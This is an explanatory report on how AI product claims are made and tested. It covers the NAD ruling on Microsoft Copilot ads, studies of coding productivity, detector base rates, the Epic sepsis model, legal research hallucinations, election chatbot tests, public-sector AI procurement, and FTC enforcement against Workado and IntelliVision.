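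The National Advertising Division reviewed several kinds of claim in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), a case it closed on 30 May. Microsoft argued that its customers were mainly technology and business managers, who usually spent about nine months in the sales process and could ask questions throughout. The Division replied that the advertisements were on a public website and that a later explanation cannot correct a misleading claim that attracted the customer.

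Microsoft had advertised that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data" and draft new material from a customer's documents. The Division accepted Microsoft's demonstrations as support for these statements, but thought the wording also implied that there were no important limits on the files. Microsoft's support pages gave limits of 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 for rewriting.

Microsoft then produced a week's records of failed uploads and shortened answers, along with customer complaints. Very few users had run into the limits, and the Division did not ask for a change. Checking such records is a sensible way to decide whether a condition left out of a claim matters, though users who already knew the limits would not have appeared in them.

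The Division was less satisfied with the word "seamlessly". Microsoft used the name Copilot for both the assistant in Word and PowerPoint and a chat tool, then called Business Chat, that could only produce text. The shared name made the chat tool look more capable than it was. A user who asked the chat tool for a presentation had to copy the text into PowerPoint by hand, and the Division recommended that Microsoft disclose this clearly.

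Microsoft claimed that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after successively longer periods with Copilot. The percentages came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The Division found that the survey measured perceived productivity, while the precise figures and time periods suggested an objective measurement. It added that people who know Copilot is supposed to make them productive may report that it does. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

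The decision does not discuss another possible explanation for the rising percentages. People who benefit little from a tool are more likely to stop using it, so the long-term users in a survey tend to be the satisfied ones. The share who report a benefit could then rise with time even if no individual became more productive.

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims during the inquiry, including "Writing a first draft 43% faster" and a projected return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years. The Division did not judge whether these were true. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it.

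Such claims remain common. Six months later, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.2 launch page by reporting that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user "says AI saves them 40–60 minutes a day".

### Programmers' measured output

Where an employer already keeps records of the work, researchers can use those instead of people's impressions. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling engineers' output within twelve months using AI, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the project accepts) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used two commercial products, Cursor and Claude Code.

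By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. Under the target's exact definition, the increase was 2.31-fold. The company had therefore beaten its target two months early, though the target had looked extravagant when its technology chief announced it.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and repairs rose along with the total, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not increase.

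The tools' share of the doubling is harder to determine. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that the tools raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time in early 2026. It might also have come from AI, for example through automatic code review, or from another change at the company. The researchers conclude that AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level.

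Conditions at the company were also unusually good. It paid for AI tools with no per-person limit, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Developers gained about 44% from starting to use AI in codebases created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software would probably gain less than the headline figure.

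Part of the burden fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady rate of reversals is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it would miss defects that take years to appear.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported the findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

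The two studies are compatible because pull requests come early in making software and releases come late. When developers write code faster, work can pile up in review, testing or decisions about what to build. The heavier load on reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied fits this explanation. Each release may also contain more changes than before, so counting releases could understate the gain. Downloads depend on how much software people want as well as how much exists.

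A vendor could honestly advertise a gain of 180%, 109%, 46% or 30% from these two studies. A buyer who wants more finished products should give the most weight to the 30% figure.

### Alarms about rare events

For products that detect something, such as a disease, fraud or AI-written text, a claim can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Vendors often quote sensitivity, the share of real cases the detector catches, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone. The user of a detector needs to know something else, which is how often an alarm is right. If a share b of all cases are real, the answer is

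sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

Suppose an accounts department buys a fraud detector with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity and runs it on 10,000 invoices, 100 of which (1%) are fraudulent. The detector flags 98 of the fraudulent invoices. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 legitimate ones, which adds 198 false alarms. Only 98 of the 296 alarms, about one in three, are correct.

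The share of real cases, called the base rate, has a very large effect.

| Share of cases that are real | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

A test set often contains equal numbers of real and harmless cases, as in the first row, because rare cases are slow to collect. The vendor may then report that 98% of alarms were correct, but a customer with a 1% base rate will find that two-thirds of its alarms are false. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of these invoices correctly, compared with the detector's 98%. The same arithmetic applies to detectors of AI-written text, such as the one Workado advertised as 98% accurate.

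The detector may still be a good purchase. Checking 296 invoices is much less work than checking 10,000, and the detector missed only two fraudulent ones. But a company that accused a supplier after every alarm would be wrong twice as often as right. For nine in ten alarms to be correct at this base rate, the vendor would have to raise the specificity to about 99.9%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had met this problem before the current generation of AI. Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

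Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They measured an AUC of 0.63. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 33% of these and correctly raised none in 83% of the others. Overall, it raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

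Epic objected that the study had not accounted for the tuning hospitals do before they use the model. A different threshold could have reduced the false alarms or caught more patients, but not both. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

In 2022 Epic revised the model to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which had been a weakness because a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients. The revised model can therefore differ between hospitals, so a good result at one is only limited evidence of how well it works at another.

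In another Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that the original version of the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time if they counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The 87% figure is correct, but it includes many warnings that came too late to tell the staff anything new.

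### Legal research tools

After several lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, legal publishers promoted research tools that look up real documents before they answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters told customers that its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale asked these companies' tools more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. This was less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, so access to legal documents helped.

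The claim and the result are partly about different things. A citation can link to a real case that does not support the sentence citing it, and LexisNexis could say that it had promised only real links. Most lawyers probably read "hallucination-free" more broadly than that. Relying on a real case for the wrong point may do as much harm as citing an imaginary one, and the mistake takes longer to find.

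Products have since improved, and the evidence in their favour is stronger. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who answered the same questions without AI. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for the lawyers. A vendor claiming to match lawyers on this type of research question could have cited this independent result. None of the tools in the Stanford study took part, so the comparison does not show how much those products had improved.

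Advertising now more often cites rankings. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a version of its model for legal work with the announcement *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). OpenAI reported first place on Harvey LAB-AA, which covers 24 areas of law, and called the product "a top performer" on two other tests, for brief writing and legal research. These tests cover much more of a lawyer's work than finding a clause, and OpenAI tested the actual legal configuration. But a first-place ranking shows only that the other products scored lower, and a law firm also needs to know how often the answers are wrong.

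### Chatbots and election questions

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations tested chatbots on questions voters might ask. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest test. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. The researchers took the questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions.

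In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic had published a much more encouraging result about Claude. It gave two of its models more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that they searched the web in 92% and 95% of cases. Anthropic concluded that people asking about the midterms were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But the test measured how often the models searched, not what information users received. A model can search and still find an old page or misread a current one, so the two results could both be correct.

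NPR reported in November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that Anthropic also questioned whether the nonprofit had tested the right product. Part of the test used Claude's developer interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Anthropic said some of its safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the website ordinary users see. Microsoft told NPR it had improved Copilot's election answers.

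Developers have raised this objection before. When researchers tested five language models on election questions in early 2024, Meta called the results "meaningless" because they did not mirror what people see when they use a chatbot, PBS reported. The objection has some merit, since a consumer chatbot may come with instructions, search settings and filters that the bare model lacks. Testers prefer the developer interface because a program can send thousands of questions through it in a day, while testing through the website is usually slower.

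The developer interface is also a product that many businesses buy. A local newspaper that built a voting assistant on Claude would use that interface and might not get the consumer website's safeguards. The disputed part of the test is therefore more relevant to the newspaper, while the website results matter more to a voter who opens the Claude app.

The nonprofit's check on the website is the right kind of response, but its value depends on how many questions it covered. An error rate of one in three on 30 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 50%, so a small check could have missed a large difference between the two versions. A better test would send the same few hundred questions to both versions on the same days, repeat each question several times, and have people mark the answers without knowing which version produced them.

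Other tests from 2026 produced very different error rates, largely because they counted different things. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. In Gardner's October sample, 5.1% of answers across all types of question contained a clear factual error.

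States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* used a different standard and found that ChatGPT and Google's AI led voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. An answer with the right date could fail this test because it didn't point to the state's website. A critic of chatbots who quotes the 90%, or a vendor who quotes the 5.1%, would need to add what the testers counted as a failure.

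## How buyers read capability claims

Benchmarks help buyers rank models, but are much less useful for deciding whether the best model is good enough for a particular job. Hardy and colleagues found this in September 2024, when they interviewed people in the United States, eight of them in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. All three groups compared models by their scores. Academic researchers often treated a higher score as success in itself. Product and policy staff wanted to know what a model could do in absolute terms, and could rarely learn this from public benchmarks. One software developer had seen benchmarks lead colleagues to make small code changes, but never to launch or cancel a product.

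An AI engineer pointed out that if every model scores 70 to 80% on a legal benchmark, a firm like the law office in the earlier example still has to decide whether to rely on them or wait for 95 or 99%. A human score on the same test would help, since 75% is more impressive if lawyers score 60%. Another engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor guide to which of two people is healthier.

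These interviews give an early and partial picture. Hardy and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, and few participants had decided against using benchmarks. Participants may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were.

Later research had similar findings. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. The interviewees built products on other companies' models and worked at organisations ranging from tiny startups to very large companies. Some looked at public rankings to narrow their search for a model. None ran a full set of standard benchmarks such as MMLU on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

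Most of them relied on their own trials instead. Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", trying the system informally and judging whether the answers felt right. Some of these checks were quite systematic. A designer of a creative-writing assistant gave it the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each line sounded like a real person when spoken aloud, and recorded marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Fifteen of the 19 worked with subject experts, and 17 collected feedback from users.

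*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) suggests that enthusiasts commonly judge models by trying their own prompts. Of the 51 volunteers surveyed, 82% had done so. They most often said that benchmarks failed to measure how well a model fitted their workflow and style. The researchers recruited the volunteers on social media, and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the share among ordinary office buyers is probably lower.

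Informal trials use the buyer's own tasks, which a public benchmark can't do, but even careful teams struggled to use the results. van der Maden and colleagues found that when a product gave a bad answer, teams often couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused it. Such a team doesn't know whether paying for a higher-scoring model would help. More money may not solve this problem. The researchers cite a study of Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

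### What vendors write on the AI FactSheet

Organisations that buy finished products have fewer chances to experiment, so they depend more on what the vendor tells them. The GovAI Coalition created the AI FactSheet to get better answers from vendors. The coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members, and more than 300 public bodies use the form. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

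Two of the researchers scored each sheet on a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, such as helping a city process building permits. Sixteen of the 39 sheets received the top score for this. Descriptions of training data received the lowest score on 22 sheets. One vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

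Performance reporting was little better. Twenty-one sheets gave no results, though 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so an agency could not compare two products on the same test.

Vendors had good commercial reasons to write the sheets as advertisements. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, and a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. The questions are also open-ended. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which would help an agency plan its budget but doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

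Detailed answers also carried risks for vendors. One expected competitors to use freedom-of-information law to obtain anything it wrote, and another regarded its methods as its main advantage over competitors. Many vendors build on a model trained by another company and don't know what data went into it. This explains many of the gaps in their answers about training data, but it is a weak excuse for missing performance results, because a vendor can test its finished product without access to the model's internals.

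Agencies hoped to use the sheets to judge for themselves whether a product met their needs and whether its risks were acceptable. Some asked about training data because they worried that the product would work less well for women and people of colour. Others had little interest in technical detail, and a city finance specialist only wanted to know how the product would solve the city's problem. The coalition's review gave agencies limited help because it mainly checked whether vendors had answered the questions, not whether the answers were accurate.

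Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is a useful start to a conversation. One vendor wrote that the conditions in which its product worked badly "totally depend on the use case". An agency can reply by describing its own use and asking for results on similar cases. Another vendor said it controlled bias through human review, so an agency could ask who the reviewers are and what they check. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but in good faith because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it.

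The researchers recommend following the sheet with pilots, independent audits or other tests, and advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from the sheet alone. Their case for dialogue is plausible, but it rests mainly on what participants told them. They did not compare purchases with and without follow-up questions from agencies. They also recruited from organisations involved with the coalition, where they themselves volunteered, so the vendors they met were probably more cooperative than most. If a conversation is private, the next agency may also have to ask the same questions.

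### Certificates, references, demonstrations and brands

When a vendor provides little evidence about performance, buyers look for other signs of quality. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often relied on security certificates. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a company's controls, especially those that protect customers' data, and the ISO 27001 standard covers how a company manages information security. A city has good reason to ask for both before handing over residents' records, but neither measures how often a chatbot answers correctly.

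References from other customers are closer to what a buyer needs, because those customers have used the product for real work. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who dealt with technology or purchasing in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). Some of the employees belonged to networks in which governments share what they have learned about AI, though those in smaller cities were less likely to know about these networks.

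A reference from another customer is more useful when that customer's work is similar to the buyer's. The two law offices in the earlier example would see the same contract assistant fail at very different rates. A vendor that supplies its own references will pick satisfied customers, who may never have measured the product's errors. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often provided no performance evaluations after a city had started using their products. Staff in one city had to develop their own metrics to find out whether the gunshot detection system it had bought still worked. A reference from that city would be much more informative than one from a city that had received no complaints.

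Demonstrations strongly influence buyers. In one city, ten employees could score each proposal on several criteria before the panel invited its top three vendors to give live demonstrations. Johnson and colleagues report that sales representatives' demonstrations shaped what city staff believed AI could do. A live demonstration shows that the product exists, can do the task at least once and is reasonably easy to operate, but it is poor evidence of reliability, partly because the vendor usually chooses the tasks.

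Letting the buyer choose the tasks would help only a little if there were few tasks. A product that handles 80% of a city's requests correctly has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting five randomly chosen requests right, and one that handles 99% correctly has a 95% chance. An official who saw both products succeed could not tell which one would fail 20 times as often.

A well-known brand may mean that the supplier will still be in business in five years and has enough staff to fix problems. It is a weaker guide to a particular product, since a company can sell very different products under one name, as Microsoft did with Copilot. Buyers who trust an existing supplier can also acquire AI features without deciding to buy them. Employees in several cities told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had added to software the city already depended on.

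City employees said they would like someone independent to vet AI products for them. Without that, they had to interpret the vendors' claims themselves.

### Buying without experts or a formal review

A city may learn little even from a vendor that answers all its questions. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains, but did not know what value would be good.

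The cities' usual checks on new software had limited use. Staff asked whether a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with their other systems, and generally assumed that it would do what its makers had programmed it to do. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program but not for a language model. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing wrong answers with the vendor.

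Vendors refused requests for information, including accuracy figures for different demographic groups. One city with a mandatory AI review rejected a product after the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead anyway. Cities often had to sign a contract before they could test a product that was behind a paywall.

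Governments acquired most AI products without formally inviting and comparing bids. Employees could buy a cheap subscription with a government purchasing card, use a free tool, accept a donation or join a contract that another government had already negotiated. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In some cities, the technology department found out about such purchases only afterwards, if at all.

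These shortcuts exist because cities use price as a rough measure of risk. The rule works well enough for office furniture, but a free chatbot can give thousands of residents the wrong advice. Better questionnaires also help less under this rule, because a city that clicks "accept" on a vendor's standard terms never sends the vendor a FactSheet. Cities can avoid this gap, as one of the seven did by sending everything that involved an outside company, including donations, through a central review.

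Johnson and colleagues held their interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, mostly in larger cities, and found participants through personal contacts. Many cities have probably improved their procedures since then. But more recent evidence from the federal government, which has far more money and staff, shows some of the same difficulties.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies for its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It also interviewed officials at those agencies and one other. Officials at all five agencies said that limited access to technical experts made buying AI harder. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, the team responsible for a system meant to speed up veterans' benefits struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because it lacked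 technical expertise.

Some agencies gave up control over testing to save time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency needed a tool to help communities plan for disasters but couldn't award a new contract in time to meet its deadlines. It used an existing contract instead, which meant it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government, received a chatbot it hadn't requested as an extra with its maintenance-tracking software.

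Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard federal contract can take two years to award. By then, the test results in the winning proposal may be for a model that the vendor has replaced more than once.

The 13 purchases were not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common each problem is. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on AI in small business contracting, also lists a lack of technical staff among the barriers to agencies' use of AI. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, which makes it harder for the next buyer to avoid the same mistakes. However, the General Services Administration runs a platform that gives agencies access to several AI models, and its staff regularly test leading models to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

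### What people conclude from a few answers

A buyer who watches a demonstration or tries a product for an afternoon has to predict thousands of answers from a few. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

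Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. They then trained a program to predict participants' reactions. It predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A single mistake in a demonstration may therefore affect buyers more than a single success.

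The researchers also asked what would happen if people used a model only where they expected it to succeed. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs α, and b is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer will be right. Using the model is worthwhile if b is greater than (1 − b)α, which means that

b > α/(1 + α).

A user needs to be more than 50% confident of success when a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, and more than 99% confident when the harm would be 99 times the benefit.

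Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs about eight models with the models' real answers, and scored each model from 0 to 1. A score of 1 would mean that people always knew in advance whether the model would be right. When mistakes and successes counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When mistakes counted 99 times as much as successes, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

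Those last two scores differ very little. With such a heavy penalty, the score depends almost entirely on what people believed about the questions a model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca about 61%. People were too optimistic about the questions each tested model got wrong, and model size made little difference. All the models are now old, and this part of the study used a program in place of human judgment, so the figures may not hold for current products.

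A better model can cause more errors if its abilities are uneven. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the stronger model solve an advanced problem may give it all three kinds of work. If it gets equal numbers of problems of each kind, a third of its answers will be wrong. The user of the weaker model soon learns to give it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The stronger model still does more useful work, so it is the better purchase for anyone who knows about the gap.

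### Judging AI as if it were a person

The mistaken conclusion in the calculus example would be sensible if it were about a human mathematician. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tested whether people apply their expectations of humans to AI. In laboratory experiments, participants drew strong conclusions about an AI system's overall performance when it failed at something people find easy or succeeded at something people find hard. These conclusions predictably distorted their beliefs and could lead to poor choices about when to use the system. In *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms*, Zaino interviews one of the researchers, Raphaël Raux, who describes people overreacting to both "hard successes and easy mistakes".

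This would help explain why difficult benchmarks work so well in advertising. A company that wants to process invoices may be impressed by a model that solves hard physics problems, although the physics result is weak evidence of how well the model processes invoices. The same company might reject a good invoice product because the product miscounted the letters in a word during the demonstration.

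Other experiments found related errors. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people tended to overestimate how well AI systems would do compared with themselves. They also expected a system good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. That experiment concerned preferences instead of accuracy, but it shows the same tendency to expect AI to resemble people.

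In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 participants used an AI tool that generated diagrams. The researchers made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the tool less when they saw more errors but, contrary to expectation, errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. Perhaps difficulty matters less when all the tasks are of one kind and people can see the failure rate for themselves. The effect could also have been too small for the experiment to detect. If the first explanation is right, a trial on enough of the buyer's own tasks would make the buyer less likely to give easy mistakes too much weight.

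### Accurate information and too little trust

Giving people better information can improve their beliefs without changing what they do. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), one group of participants received information about an AI system's recommendations and another did not. Afterwards, the informed group estimated the system's overall accuracy at 68.2% on average, compared with 67.0% for the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

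The averages understate individual errors because some participants guessed much too high and others much too low. The typical informed participant was wrong by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 18.4 in the other group, so the information reduced the error by about a quarter. But the two groups did not differ meaningfully in how they revised their own judgments after seeing the AI's recommendations. This result is discouraging for vendors or regulators who hope a clearer accuracy figure will lead to better decisions, though it comes from only one experiment.

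People can also trust a system less than it deserves. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm's forecasts after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites both this experiment and recent evidence of the opposite error, in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. So there is no general rule that buyers should trust AI more or less than they do.

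*Human Learning about AI* includes a field experiment in which excessive distrust reduced the use of a real product, a chatbot that gives parents advice. Potential users lost much more trust after an unhelpful answer if it was unlike what they would have expected from a person, even though it was no less informative than other unhelpful answers. They also became less willing to use the chatbot. A vendor might therefore win customers by making its product's failures look more human, without making the product more reliable.

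People's confidence in their own judgment may also contribute to their distrust of AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared people using a more accurate AI system with people using a less accurate one. Those with the weaker system rated AI lower relative to human judgment, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Across both groups, participants who thought they could outperform the AI tended to depart further from its scores, with a correlation of 0.34. An experienced lawyer or accountant testing a new product might therefore dismiss some of its correct answers, and a manager who relied on that expert's opinion would underrate the product.

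## What regulators have done about false and unsupported AI claims

In the United States, a company must have evidence for claims about how well its product works before it advertises them. This rule is decades older than current AI products and has no exception for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main enforcer, under a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Since 2024 it has brought a series of cases over AI products, mostly against companies that advertised abilities that they had not properly tested or that did not exist.

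### The Federal Trade Commission's test

Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choice. The FTC does not have to show that the claim or omission actually misled anyone.

If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers aren't liable for unreasonable misunderstandings, and the FTC's statement gives the example of someone who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also considers the whole advertisement, so accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. A truthful explanation later in the sales process may come too late.

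What counts as reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, "92% pass@4" might be fair in a message to AI engineers but misleading on a website for law offices.

Companies can rarely argue that a performance claim was immaterial. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to customers, and it usually presumes the same about information on performance, safety and cost.

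Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making an objective claim. In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim implies the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller that guesses therefore breaks the law even if the guess turns out to be right, though the FTC often considers it inappropriate to bring a case once later evidence has proved the claim true.

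How much evidence a seller needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. A claim that software detects sepsis needs much stronger evidence than a claim that it sorts holiday photographs.

If an advertisement describes its own evidence, with a phrase such as "tests prove", the seller must have at least that evidence. Similarly, a company that accurately quotes a benchmark score from a real test has support for what it literally said, so any dispute will be about what else the advertisement implied.

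Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, needs no evidence. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, quotes a US appeals court that recognised two kinds: boasting that no reasonable buyer would rely on, and a general claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. But context can turn praise into a factual claim. The FTC once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in an advertisement for a television antenna, because the surrounding claims encouraged customers to take it seriously. A phrase like "the best model for lawyers" might similarly become a factual claim beside a table of test scores.

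The claim "reviews contracts with 92% accuracy" on the invented contract assistant's website is objective and would probably influence a law office. The 92% comes from a real system card, but the vendor's evidence is a test of whether the system can find a clause in four attempts. If a reasonable lawyer would take the claim to cover a full review done once, the vendor has no evidence to support it.

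### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text for $49 a month. It claimed on its website that the detector was 98.3% accurate on writing from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the model behind the product. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online with their test results.

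The students had trained the detector on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company told them the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia. The students had published results for both kinds of text.

| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
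| Best accuracy on non-academic text, human and AI-written | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI-written text that the model caught | 53.2% |

The 98.3% score was therefore real, but it was measured on a kind of text that few customers had. Workado could have found the more relevant figures in the same place.

The FTC's publicity also simplified the results. Its FTC press release of April 2025 gives the product's accuracy on general text as 53%, and quotes an official saying that it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is only the detector's sensitivity. Its accuracy on general text was as high as 74.5%. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the share of human texts it correctly left alone, s, follows from

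0.745 = (0.532 + s)/2,

which gives s = 95.8%. The detector would then wrongly flag about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin would flag half of them. If a tenth of an editor's submissions were AI-written, about 58% of the detector's alarms would be correct. That is too unreliable for accusing a writer, and nowhere near what Workado advertised, but it is better than chance.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. For 20 years, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it must also describe that evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The order requires no payment. Publishing the evidence could help buyers more than a fine would, because it would have shown them that the test used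 academic text. However, the requirement applies only to Workado.

### IntelliVision's accuracy and bias claims

IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers, which built it into products such as home security systems. In presentations, it told these manufacturers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. On its website, it claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", had been trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photograph or video.

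IntelliVision had sent its software for testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that publishes its results. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, by December 2023 the software was not among NIST's 100 best on one important measure, how often a system fails to match two images of the same person. NIST had also found that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The ranking contradicts a claim to be among the most accurate, though it does not show how many more mistakes the software made than its competitors.

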